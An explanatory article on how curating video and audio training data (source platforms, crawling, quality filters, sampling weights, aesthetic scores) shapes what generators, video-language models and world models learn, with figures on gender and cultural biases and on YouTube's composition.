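# How the curation of video and audio training data shapes what AI models learn to do

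## What a video training corpus is and what curating it can change

A video training corpus is the footage from which an AI model learns, including its sound and any accompanying text. The largest now hold tens of millions of hours. Developers use such a corpus mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict or reconstruct a broad range of material. Smaller post-training stages then adjust the model, for example using human preferences. Curation covers every choice about what to include in the corpus, how to label it and how often to use it in training. Since nobody can watch that much video, developers make most of these choices indirectly, by setting a score threshold, writing instructions for a captioning model or choosing a sampling rate.

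### What the models learn to predict

Video generators produce video from text or images. During training, software adds random noise to a clip, a short stretch of video usually from one continuous shot. The network learns to predict how to get from the noisy version back to the clean one, guided by the clip's caption, a text description of what it shows. When a user later types a prompt, the generator starts from pure noise and works towards a video that fits the words. Alibaba trained its generator Wan this way on billions of images and videos, according to *Wan* (2025).

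Video-language models take video as input and answer in text. They learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text paired with the footage, such as a description of it or the answer to a question about it.

World models predict how a scene will unfold, often given an action. For example, a robot's world model can take one picture of a table and a series of motor commands and generate the video that the robot's camera should record next. Robotics developers want to use these models as simulators because trials with real robots are slow and expensive and can break things.

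Many speech and sound models turn audio into a string of codes and learn to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes such a model, pretrained on more than 100 million hours of audio.

These kinds of model are starting to merge. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single network that answers questions about video, generates video with sound, and predicts the results of a robot's actions. NVIDIA still assembled separate data for the part that interprets video and the part that generates it.

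### From raw footage to training example

Developers divide the work in different ways. Jin and Luo, in *Data Curation*, a guide to NVIDIA's tools, list seven stages, while the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) makes do with three. Five steps cover nearly everything:

1. Collection. The developer gathers raw video from its own holdings and from the open web. For its world model Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA processed more than 200 million raw videos, as it reports in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025).
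2. Cutting into clips. Software finds the points where one shot gives way to the next and splits the video there. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), on a model that generates interactive worlds, describes a first division into five-minute segments and a second at the shot boundaries.
3. Filtering. Programs score each clip for properties such as sharpness, motion, overlaid text and visual appeal, and drop those that miss a threshold. Safety filters look for sexual, violent or illegal material. Deduplication removes near-copies.
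4. Captioning. Another model, usually a video-language model, writes a description of each clip.
5. Weighting. The developer decides how often each kind of surviving clip appears in training. Wan's developers sampled chats and interviews less often because little moves in them, and gave aerial shots and other footage dominated by camera movement a much lower priority.

The order of the steps varies, and some are repeated. *Hy-Nomas* describes changing the sampling shares between training stages to correct weaknesses that had appeared in the model.

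Curation discards most footage. NVIDIA cut the raw video for Cosmos-Predict2.5 into more than 6 billion clips and kept about 200 million, a share it puts at about 4%, compared with 30% for the previous version. It ran the filters that use less compute first and left the most precise check, by a vision-language model, until last because that check uses the most. This order is sensible, but the vision-language model never checks clips that the less precise filters have already rejected.

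### Dispositions and capabilities

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to say, do or depict when the prompt leaves the matter open. Researchers who measure AI behaviour often use "propensity" for much the same thing as disposition. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity. Tendencies need a different kind of scale from skills because more skill rarely hurts, but a system can be too cautious for one task and too reckless for another. Each item therefore comes with a range, on a scale from −3 to +3, within which the system's preferred answer is the right one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that taking propensities into account as well as capabilities improves predictions of a model's performance. For instance, a system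 with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest.

Curation can change a model's disposition while leaving the matching capability almost intact. Suppose a hypothetical corpus has 100,000 clips of doctors, of which 60,000 show men and 40,000 show women. A filter's pass rate, the share of a given kind of material that survives it, is 50% for the clips of men and 30% for the clips of women. That leaves 30,000 clips of men and 12,000 of women, so the share showing men rises from 60% to 71%. A generator that reproduced the frequencies in the filtered corpus would show a man about seven times in ten when prompted for "a doctor". It would still have 12,000 clips from which to learn how to show a woman when a prompt asks for one.

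Real generators do show this pattern, though not necessarily for this reason. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) requested 100 videos for each of four occupations, using prompts such as "a doctor is working". The videos mostly showed doctors and chief executives as men and nurses as women. When the prompt specified a gender, the videos followed it for every occupation, so the generators were already capable of showing both. Zhong and colleagues trace the skew mainly to the text encoder, a separate model that was trained on captioned images and converts the prompt into numbers before the generator starts. In the open generator Open-Sora, adjusting the encoder's output cut their measure of imbalance for doctors from 0.107 to 0.021, where zero means parity. They did not retrain the generator on different footage, so the video corpus may contribute too. But a model's habits can't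 be inferred from its video data alone, because some may come from still images that another developer curated years earlier.

In tests reported in *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), OpenAI's Sora depicted nurses only as women. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) reports a similar bias in speech models. When the instruction gave only an occupation, the models tended to produce male voices for jobs such as mechanic and plumber, although one model showed no significant bias in several comparisons.

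*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how video-language models judge what is normal in different cultures. The researchers showed 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had to name a social norm that applied to each clip, decide whether the characters followed it, and cite evidence. Annotators from the relevant culture then corrected the answers, changing 18 to 26% of the entries for the American shows and 42 to 53% for the Chinese ones. In a second test, seven smaller models judged whether a scene followed or broke a given norm. When the characters had followed the norm, the odds of a right answer were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones, but there was no clear difference for violations. This second test measures a capability at least as much as a disposition. The researchers suspect that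 the gap comes from a lack of culturally varied training data, partly because larger models did not do reliably better, but they did not test this by changing the data.

NVIDIA added a set of clips of human movement to the training data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a world model, so that robots could simulate human behaviour when they plan. A clip qualified only if people appeared in more than 40% of its frames, no frame showed more than eight people, and at least one person filled 3% or more of the picture. These rules exclude crowds and clips in which someone only passes through briefly. A model trained on this set might predict people in a kitchen better than people on a busy station platform, but this is a guess, since the rest of the corpus also contains people.

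There is firmer evidence about how such models expect a robot's own actions to turn out. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, took robot tasks that had gone well and altered the commands so that the task should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. Across 12 model configurations they found a widespread tendency to generate a success anyway, which they call optimism bias. Their explanation starts from the data: robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They write the model's prediction as a product of two parts:

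p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The prior is what usually follows from a scene like this one, which in the training data is nearly always success. The residual is the influence of the particular action. If the prior is strong enough, a bad command barely changes the video. This is still a hypothesis, because the benchmark compares finished models rather than models that differ only in their data. However, *Robotic Video World Models* cites several recent studies suggesting that footage of failed attempts is critical for making these models respond to actions.

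### The scale of a corpus

The best public reference point for the size of a video training corpus is an open one that Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues assembled from video links in a public web crawl (*LAION-BVD*, 2026). It contains 80 million videos averaging 10.1 minutes each, or 13.5 million hours in total.

| What to count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time without a break | 13.5 million ÷ 8,766 hours in a year | about 1,540 years |
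| Viewing time as a full-time job | 13.5 million ÷ 2,000 hours a year | 6,750 working years |
| Still frames, at one per second | 13.5 million × 3,600 | 48.6 billion |
| Spoken words, at 150 a minute | 13.5 million × 60 × 150 | about 120 billion |

Developers' own collections are of similar size or larger. Tencent started with more than 10 million hours of raw video and ended with about 800 million clips for pretraining, according to the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). NVIDIA processed 35 million hours for Cosmos-Predict2.5. Xiaomi's audio collection totals 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

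The estimate of 120 billion spoken words is an upper limit, since it assumes that somebody talks without pause in every video, including the music videos. That many words make roughly 160 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while text corpora for large language models run to trillions. A complete transcript of the open corpus would therefore be a minor addition to a text corpus. Xiaomi's model represents each second of audio with 200 codes, so the sound from the same 13.5 million hours would come to about 9.7 trillion codes. Much of the difference is information that a transcript leaves out, such as accent, tone of voice, music, or the sound of a door closing in the next room.

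### How video differs from text as something to curate

A developer can find out what a text corpus contains about vaccines by searching for the word and reading the results. A keyword search of a video corpus covers only the text around the footage, such as titles, tags, transcripts or machine-written captions, and that text has large gaps. Only 58.2% of the videos in LAION-BVD have even a language tag. Hochlehnert and colleagues captioned 55 million of an estimated 1.8 billion clips, or about 3%. The captioning model was given at most 32 frames of each clip and instructed to use 20 words or fewer, and a search of the captions can't find anything they left out.

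A video's meaning is also spread over picture, speech, other sound and editing, and none of these can reliably stand in for the rest. Varimalla and colleagues gave one model the transcript alone, the picture alone, or both, and scored its judgements about norms on a scale where 100 is perfect. On the American clips, the model scored 69.4 with the transcript and 55.6 with the picture. On the Chinese clips, it scored 42.5 with the transcript and 61.5 with the picture, and adding the transcript to the picture brought no improvement. The researchers speculate that poorer Chinese transcription and a greater reliance on gesture and gaze in the Chinese shows may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a filter that used only transcripts would work unevenly across the two sets of clips.

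Sound poses another problem because it may not come from anything on the screen. *Cosmos 3* notes that a narrator's voice often describes events without being caused by them, and that added music can drown out the sounds of the events themselves. For a later training stage, NVIDIA therefore kept speech only where it matched the lips of a visible face, and removed most background music. This helps a model learn which sounds belong to which events, but it also removes commentary, which may be the only guide to interpreting the pictures in a documentary or news report.

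Cutting videos into clips has a similar drawback. Hochlehnert and colleagues split 2.4 million videos for captioning, which yielded an average of about 23 clips per video, with a mean length of 11 seconds. Splitting removes whatever an editor conveyed by placing one shot after another. A staged fight from a comedy and a real one from a street camera can become nearly the same training example. Text pipelines split documents too, but a paragraph usually carries more of its own context than an 11-second clip.

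It is also impractical for people to check every clip in a large video corpus. To annotate 515 clips, a little over two hours of television, Varimalla and colleagues collected more than 3,000 human judgements, even though a model had drafted every answer first. At the same rate, LAION-BVD would need about 19 billion judgements. Using software is less work, but checking a clip with a vision-language model still takes enough computation that NVIDIA does it only for clips that have passed every other filter. Audits of a whole corpus therefore have to rely on samples and automatic searches.

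## Sources: how platforms and crawlers choose the footage first

NVIDIA kept about 4% of the clips it cut for Cosmos-Predict2.5, but much of the selection happens before a developer collects any footage. Uploaders decide what to film and publish. Platforms remove some of it and recommend a small part of the rest. Crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find, reach only the videos that web pages link to. All three affect what a developer collects from the open web.

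### What people upload

Most open video corpora draw on YouTube, which doesn't publish a list of its videos or let researchers draw a random sample. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst drew one by trying random video identifiers and recording the ones that led to a video. Each identifier has 11 characters and is one of about 18.4 quintillion possibilities. *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) compares the method to dialling random telephone numbers. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use.

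YouTube's identifiers are much sparser. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that the group made more than a billion guesses for each video it found, and that a university computing cluster took months to find about 10,000. The researchers then used this sample to check a faster method, which relies on an oddity in how YouTube's search engine handles identifiers containing a hyphen. The two methods gave similar results, so later studies use the faster one. By mid-2024 the estimate was about 15 billion public videos, totalling 2.3 billion hours. LAION-BVD, the open corpus of 80 million videos, holds roughly 0.5 per cent of those videos.

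The median YouTube video has 41 views, and about 4% of videos have none. Zuckerman and McGrady found family birthdays, homework assignments, condominium board meetings, classified ads and messages to friends in their samples. They had planned to record how uploaders edited their videos and made money from them, but so little of the material was professional that these questions were mostly irrelevant. Many uploaders don't want a large audience, since someone advertising a car, for example, needs only one buyer.

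Uploaders' category labels are a poor guide to what videos contain. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), almost 56% of sampled videos were in "People & Blogs", the category YouTube assigns by default, and just under 13% were in "Gaming". When the researchers watched a subset and coded it by hand, nearly 30% of the videos were about video games.

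English is the most common language on YouTube, at 28% of videos, and about 20 languages have at least 1% each. Speakers of different languages also use the site differently. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, compared English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian videos from a random sample of 246,381. The median Hindi video lasted 29 seconds, compared with 119 seconds for English, and more than half of the Hindi videos were uploaded in 2023. McGrady and colleagues suspect that India's 2020 ban on TikTok sent makers of short videos to YouTube, which would have changed the supply of Hindi footage there.

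### What platforms promote

In each of the four languages, the top 1% of YouTube videos received between 85 and 94% of all views. Audience taste explains some of this concentration, but the platform's recommendations drive almost three-quarters of its traffic, according to a figure Zuckerman and McGrady cite.

YouTube's former "Trending" page gives a rare view of what the company promoted to everyone in a country, before any personalisation. Goncalves and Ng (2025), in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)*, recorded the page four times a day in 104 countries until YouTube retired it in July 2025. Videos had a median of 437,571 views when they first appeared there, more than 10,000 times the site-wide median. In the United States, gaming, entertainment, music and sports made up about 69% of the list, and the National Football League and National Basketball Association channels had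 the most trending videos.

A developer who sets a minimum view count selects videos partly by what YouTube recommended. This can also change the mix of languages, even if the developer doesn't filter by language. In McGrady and colleagues' samples, 4.33% of Spanish videos had more than 10,000 views, compared with 2.45% of Hindi videos. If a developer started with a million videos in each language, a threshold of 10,000 views would leave 43,300 in Spanish and 24,500 in Hindi, reducing the Hindi share from 50% to 36%.

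The evidence is less clear on whether such a rule favours English. The Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) covers one week of uploads from popular channels. Only 17% of the videos were in English, but they had a median of 13,316 views in their first week, compared with 3,028 for videos in other languages. In the later random samples, however, English videos were slightly less likely than Spanish or Russian ones to pass 10,000 views. The advantage Pew found may exist only among large channels, or it may have faded since 2019.

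Footage found through search also reflects the platform's preferences. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) warn that samples built from keyword searches contain too many popular videos, because platforms have a commercial reason to rank those first. A developer who searches YouTube for "cooking" gets the videos that YouTube expects people to watch, which may look quite different from most cooking that people film.

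### An early example: MERLOT

The training data for MERLOT, a model that learned from video frames and transcribed speech, shows the combined effect of these choices. Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) wanted the corpus to be as diverse as possible, so they gathered 27 million candidate videos from a collection of instructional videos, a collection of lifestyle vlogs, and YouTube's automatic suggestions for popular topics such as "science" and "home improvement". They then cut these to about 6 million by dropping videos that had no English speech transcript, ran for more than 20 minutes, belonged to categories such as video game commentary, or had a thumbnail unlikely to show any objects.

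Around 30% of the selected data was local broadcast news, while only about 2% of English videos in McGrady and colleagues' random sample carry the label "News & Politics". The two figures come from different years and labelling methods, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain all of it. Local news segments probably fit the rules so well because they are short, in clear English, and full of people and objects. The rule against game commentary also removed part of what may be the most common kind of upload on the site. None of the rules mentions news, so someone reading the filter settings would have had little reason to expect this result.

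Zellers and colleagues also ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, and found several categories about crime. They predicted that training on this material could teach a model racist patterns. They cited research that local news in the United States sometimes covers crime in a racist and sensationalised way, and that people who watch more of it hold more explicitly racialised beliefs about crime. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test the model for such patterns, and a correlation among human viewers is weak evidence about what a network learns from still frames and transcripts.

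The researchers also acknowledged the influence of popularity. They downloaded the videos without using YouTube's recommender, but because they had filtered by views, they wrote that they were "implicitly filtering based on this algorithm". It is also unclear whether leaving out the news would have helped. A model trained on the mixed corpus scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a test of common-sense questions about images than one trained on an equal-sized corpus of only instructional videos. The two corpora differed in much more than the amount of news, so this comparison can't show what the news itself contributed.

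### What a crawler finds

Hochlehnert and colleagues began building LAION-BVD by extracting video links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, instead of searching YouTube. They used every release available in March 2024 and set no minimum view count.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate video links | 4.7 billion | |
| Links to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion | 1.3 billion | 28% |
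| Downloads attempted | 130 million | 10% |
| Videos obtained | 80 million | about 60% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues kept only links to three platforms, to ensure that the videos were accessible and of good quality. This removed 3.4 billion links, more than any later step. One drawback is that the corpus has nothing taken directly from TikTok, where, according to Zheng and colleagues, most uploads come from outside the United States and use is heaviest in Asia.

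The step from 1.3 billion links to 130 million attempts is harder to judge, because the published account of the collection does not explain which links the team tried. If the team worked in order of date or popularity instead of picking links at random, the mix of videos would have changed. About 50 million attempts then failed. A link can fail because the uploader deleted the video or made it private, or because the platform removed it or blocked the download, and each cause would leave a different gap in the collection.

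Of the videos obtained, 97.1% came from YouTube, 2.0% from Dailymotion and 0.9% from Vimeo. The largest categories were People & Blogs (22%), Music (13%) and Entertainment (10%). Among the videos with a language tag, about half were in English, followed by Spanish (9%), Russian (8%) and Japanese (5%). The random samples offer a baseline for these numbers:

| Property | Random samples of YouTube | LAION-BVD |
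|---|---|---|
| Median length | 29 seconds (Hindi) to 148 seconds (Spanish) | 210 seconds |
| Videos in the default category, People & Blogs | almost 56% | 22% |
| Music, as a share of videos outside the default category | 6 to 13%, depending on language | about 17% |
| English, as a share of videos with a known language | about 32% | about half |
| Hindi, as a share of videos with a known language | 10.5% | 5% or less |

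In every row, LAION-BVD is skewed away from casual uploads. A crawl of links should produce this skew, because a video enters the corpus only if somebody put its address on a web page. People link to music videos, tutorials and news reports, but a birthday greeting that a family shares in a private chat leaves no link for a crawler to follow. Zuckerman and McGrady are investigating whether many short Hindi videos are messages of this kind, which would help explain why Hindi is so scarce in the crawl.

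Age may account for part of the difference, though. The archive's older pages link to older videos, which predate the boom in short clips and Hindi uploads. The language figures also come from different methods, since the random samples used software to identify the language from the audio and LAION-BVD used tags. Hochlehnert and colleagues don't report view counts, which would be the most direct test of how far a crawl of links favours popular videos.

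Some datasets select footage by a much narrower criterion than a link. For their audio dataset AudSem, described in *AudSemThinker*, Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues (2025) searched YouTube subtitles for bracketed descriptions of sounds, which uploaders add for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. This gave them descriptions written by people and almost no overlap with AudioSet, which many other audio datasets reuse. But McGrady and colleagues found that user-uploaded subtitles are very rare in a random sample of YouTube videos. A sound could get into AudSem only if the video's maker had described sounds in writing, which probably favours professional productions over phone recordings. Later checks cut 5.3 million samples to 213,908, but they could not add sounds that the subtitle search had missed.

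### Platform moderation in place of a safety filter

Hochlehnert and colleagues applied no safety filter when they collected LAION-BVD because they reasoned that the three platforms already moderate harmful and unsafe content. This reasoning has some merit. The Amherst group originally set out to study harmful speech on YouTube and had trouble finding it, even in transcripts from channels that others had flagged as extremist. The group could not say how common such speech was across the site, because nobody outside YouTube knew at the time how many videos the site held. Still, moderated platforms are surely a safer source than a crawl of every site that hosts video.

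Still, even a very low rate matters at this scale. If one video in 10,000 broke the rules and escaped notice, a corpus of 80 million would contain 8,000 of them. Enforcement also varies by language. Zheng and colleagues describe research that combined their random samples with the moderator counts that European law requires platforms to publish, and measured how unequally platforms staff different languages. A corpus that relies on moderation is likely to be less clean in the languages with the fewest moderators relative to the amount of video.

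A larger problem is that moderation answers a different question. A platform's rules decide what people may watch. They forbid things such as pornography, graphic violence for its own sake, threats, scams and incitement to hatred. They permit a great deal that a developer might not want a model to imitate or treat as normal:

- Advertising. Of the eleven trending videos that reached the most countries in Goncalves and Ng's data, one was an Apple product launch and another a trailer for the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.
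- Partisan persuasion. Campaign videos and one-sided commentary are legitimate political speech. On Korean YouTube, which has an unusually high share of news, Zuckerman and McGrady report some evidence of right-leaning commentary in the style of a podcast.
- Sensational news. The local crime coverage that worried Zellers and colleagues came from ordinary broadcasters and had passed moderation.
- Misleading claims that fall short of a violation or go unnoticed. Goncalves and Ng cite a study from 2020 in which more than a quarter of the most-viewed videos about COVID-19 contained misleading claims.

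A site that banned advertising or political argument would be much less useful to the public, so allowing them is not a failure of moderation. But a viewer can usually recognize an advertisement, whereas a model receives it as one more example of how the world looks and how people talk. Hochlehnert and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that their corpus may contain biases and stereotypes despite the platforms' moderation, and that models may inherit them.

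Platforms also change their moderation rules. In December 2020 YouTube began removing new videos claiming that widespread fraud had changed the result of that year's US presidential election, and in June 2023 it announced it would stop. Two developers using the same software and settings, one in 2022 and the other in 2024, could therefore have collected different material about that election. LAION-BVD mixes the effects of several periods, because its links come from many years of web pages but each video had to be online on the day of the download. A video that YouTube deleted under an old rule normally stays missing after the rule lapses, though a new upload making the same claim can enter the dataset. Anyone who relies on moderation as a filter would need to record the download dates and the rules in force at the time, just as they would record the version of a classifier.

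### One host for video, millions for text

Text corpora often start from the same archive, Common Crawl, but their sources are far less concentrated than those of video datasets. A single Common Crawl release contains pages from tens of millions of websites, which have different owners and different rules. Many have no moderation, so a developer of a text model could hardly argue that the hosts had already filtered for safety. That argument is more plausible for video because one company hosts nearly all of it.

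The same concentration makes that company's choices harder to avoid. When millions of site owners each decide what to publish, some of their preferences offset one another, but a change to YouTube's rules or recommendations affects most of the available footage at once and in the same direction. Adding more datasets may not help much, since the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of training data, has also found that YouTube dominates video datasets generally. Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey of earlier collections lists four (Panda-70M, Koala-36M, VAST-27M and VidGen) that all derive from HD-VILA-100M, a set of 3.3 million YouTube videos. A fifth, OpenVid-1M, draws partly on Panda-70M. A developer who combined them without removing duplicates would train a model on some of the same footage several times.

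Video from these platforms also looks different from other images on the web. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared 100,000 frames from their videos with 100,000 pictures from Re-LAION, an image dataset also drawn from Common Crawl. They used the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are, based on the features an image-recognition model extracts from them. Two separate samples from Re-LAION were 0.16 apart, while the video frames were 33.92 from Re-LAION. We can't tell from this distance what the difference consists of, but it is large enough to make an audit of web images a poor substitute for an audit of video.

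A dominant host can also restrict access. To download their 80 million videos, Hochlehnert and colleagues used 2,000 virtual servers and routed their requests through home internet connections. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which they attribute partly to companies scraping it for AI training data. A change in how the site delivers video has also made yt-dlp, a widely used download program, less reliable. LAION-BVD's developers used it to collect their corpus, and the Amherst group uses it for the random samples that let researchers compare such a corpus with YouTube as a whole.

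## Quality filters and sampling weights

Developers with millions of hours of downloaded video must still choose which clips to train on. Most filters assess how the picture looks and moves, regardless of its subject. But sharp and blurred footage tend to show different things, so filtering for picture quality also changes which people, places and topics appear in the corpus.

### Wan's pipeline

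Few developers publish much about their filters. *VidaForge* (2026), which introduces a set of open tools for curating video, compares how many words the technical reports on leading models spend on data processing. Many spend few or none. *Wan*, on Alibaba's video generator, is more forthcoming and describes these steps:

1. Basic checks. Programs measure how much of the frame text covers and drop anything with too much. A classifier from LAION, a German non-profit, gives each item an aesthetic score, which estimates how attractive people would find the picture, and the lowest scorers go. Other classifiers remove sexual material, overexposed or blurred pictures, and AI-generated images. Videos must last more than four seconds. Where there is a watermark, a logo or a black border, the software crops it out and keeps the rest. These checks remove about half of the data.
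2. Clustering. Software sorts what remains into 100 groups of similar items and takes some from each, so that rare kinds of footage don't vanish.
3. Human scoring. People rate samples from every cluster from 1 to 5. A model trained on their ratings then scores everything else.
4. Grading the motion. Each video goes into one of six grades.

| Grade of motion | Typical footage | What the developers did |
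|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Large, smooth, clear movement | Used it |
| Medium | Noticeable movement, but with several subjects or a partly hidden one | Used it in pretraining |
| Static | Chats and interviews | Sampled it less often |
| Camera-driven | Aerial shots | Gave it much lower priority |
| Low quality | Crowded streets, no clear main subject | Excluded it |
| Shaky | Amateur recordings | Excluded it |

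The developers made these choices for technical reasons. They found that crowded scenes made training less efficient and the generated motion worse, and that even a share of AI-generated images under 10% could significantly harm the model.

For post-training, they selected data more strictly. They took the top 20% of images as rated by the scoring model, collected more by hand to fill in missing concepts, and picked millions of videos across 12 categories such as animals, vehicles and the arts.

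### What leaves with the bad footage

*Wan*'s developers do not report what the excluded footage showed, so its social content can only be inferred. A rule against crowded streets probably removes markets, protests, religious processions and rush hours. It should also remove more footage from dense cities than from suburbs, and a generator trained on the remainder might show emptier streets than many people live on.

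Shaky amateur footage includes much of what families film and much of what bystanders record at arrests, accidents and floods, where there is often no professional camera. The text filter is likely to catch news reports with captions, lectures with slides, foreign-language dialogue with subtitles, and videos captioned for deaf viewers. Sampling interviews less often reduces the share of footage in which people explain themselves at length.

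*VidaForge* provides the nearest thing to a measurement of how quality filters change a dataset's subject matter. It ran 716,000 clips through filters for exposure and contrast, motion, aesthetics and visible text, removed near-copies, and kept the rejected clips for comparison. It then used a video model to place the clips on a map where similar content lies close together. Selected and rejected clips were concentrated in different regions, so the filters had changed the subject matter as well as the picture quality. The map doesn't show which subjects became less common, but anyone could work this out from the scores and content labels that the public version of the dataset includes for every clip. The collection is also unusual, since nearly 30% of the clips in the public version are food scenes.

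The exposure and contrast test accounted for 45.9% of the rejections, counting each clip under the first rule it failed. The test seems neutral, but it can select for content. A clip generally fails if the median brightness of its frames is below about 18.5% of the maximum, even if it is a correctly exposed video of a dark scene, such as a concert or a candlelit ceremony. It also fails if more than about 9.5% of the picture is almost black. Black bars fill about 68% of the picture when a vertical phone video is placed in a widescreen frame, so the clip scores zero unless the developer crops the bars first, as Wan's developers did.

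Developers were still filtering in much the same way in 2026. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a paper on another video generator, describes removing clips with very little motion and clips with a great deal, because high-motion clips often contain cuts, jitter or an unstable camera. It also describes removing the darkest, brightest and least attractive clips. *VideoWeave* (2026) describes discarding videos with overlaid text, nearly static subjects or unstable cameras, and *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) lists low aesthetic quality, blur and lack of motion as grounds for removal. Such rules can remove nearly all the clips. *SymphoMotion* (2026) starts from one million, of which about 35,000 passed the tests for aesthetics, text and motion.

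Neither *Motif-Video 2B* nor *VideoWeave* includes Wan's rule against crowded streets among its motion filters, although *VideoWeave*'s rule against "ambiguous dynamics" could cover many of the same scenes. How developers treat interviews depends on what the model is for. *ALIVE* (2026), a paper on a model that generates video with sound, describes balancing scenes with and without speech, since a model that has to produce speech needs many examples of people talking.

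### How small differences add up

The earlier example of the doctors involved one filter with two pass rates. The general formula is:

p′_g = p_g r_g / Σ_h p_h r_h

Here p_g is group g's share of the footage before filtering, r_g is its pass rate, and p′_g is its share afterwards. The sum runs over all groups, so the new shares add up to one. If a clip has to pass several filters, r_g is the share of the group that passes all of them, which is the product of the separate pass rates when the filters act independently.

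Suppose that groups A and B each make up half of a corpus, and that every filter passes 60% of A's clips and 50% of B's:

| Filters passed | Surviving clips from A | Surviving clips from B | A's share of the corpus | B's share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 25% | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 12.5% | 63% | 37% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 6.3% | 67% | 33% |

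A developer who checked any one of these filters might accept the difference in pass rates, but after four of them A outnumbers B by about two to one. *AlayaWorld* (2026) describes a real pipeline in which a clip must pass six classes of filter. Six filters with the pass rates in the example would leave a dataset that is 75% A and 25% B.

Real filters aren't independent, however. A blurred clip may fail both the blur test and the aesthetic test, but a developer can remove it only once. In *VidaForge*, about 70,000 of the 364,000 rejected clips met more than one condition for rejection. This overlap usually makes the result less lopsided than the table suggests. Two filters can also favour different groups and partly cancel each other out.

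Stricter cutoffs can widen a gap between groups even when the scoring model stays the same. Suppose two groups of clips, A and B, are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but A's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the filter keeps the top half of all clips, 54% of those kept come from A. That share rises to 59% if it keeps the top 10%, and to 63% if it keeps the top 1%. Developers do set cutoffs this high. *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026) describes keeping the top half of videos for consistency between frames, then the top half of those for aesthetics. *ContentV* (2025) describes a later training stage that used only clips in the top 10% for both aesthetics and motion.

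Sampling weights enter the formula the same way pass rates do. If interviews make up 20% of the surviving clips and the developer samples them a quarter as often as the rest, they make up 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%, of what the model trains on. All the interviews are still in the corpus, so the change would not show up in a list of its contents.

Wan's clusters offer some protection, because rare footage with low scores doesn't have to compete with everything else. But the developers formed the clusters after the basic checks, so clustering can't restore anything from the half of the data they had already removed. The motion grades can also thin out a cluster of street scenes again. Clustering also doesn't correct imbalances inside a cluster. In a cluster of people talking indoors, for example, the highest-scoring clips may still come mostly from well-lit studios. An average cluster holds 1%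 of the data, so a small community is unlikely to have its own.

Other developers balance their data at different points. *Conditional Residual Prediction* balances concepts before filtering for visual appeal and motion, so the filtering could upset the balance. Motif's developers balanced subject areas only in the last stage of training.

### What an aesthetic score measures

Many developers rely on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Wan's developers used it, and so did *VideoWeave* and *SymphoMotion* in 2026. The predictor takes the numbers that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, produces for an image and converts them into a single score.

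In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on about 1.2 billion captioned images from the web, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. They compared images above and below a score of 6.5, which researchers often use as the threshold for high quality. Only about 625,000 of the web images reach that score.

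For the web images, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log [P(kept | term) / P(kept)]

"Term" means the caption contains a given word, and "kept" means the image scores at least 6.5. If 1% of all images pass but 2% of those with "woman" in the caption do, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the cutoff removes a larger share of these images than average. In the notation of the pass-rate formula, PMI is log(p′_g / p_g), the logarithm of the factor by which the filter multiplied a group's share.

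"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of any identity term the researchers searched for, and appeared in 15,706 captions above the cutoff. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below it. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions above the cutoff, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. These counts are small partly because web captions seldom use the words, so PMI is a fairer measure of the filter. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to score above the cutoff than those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims.

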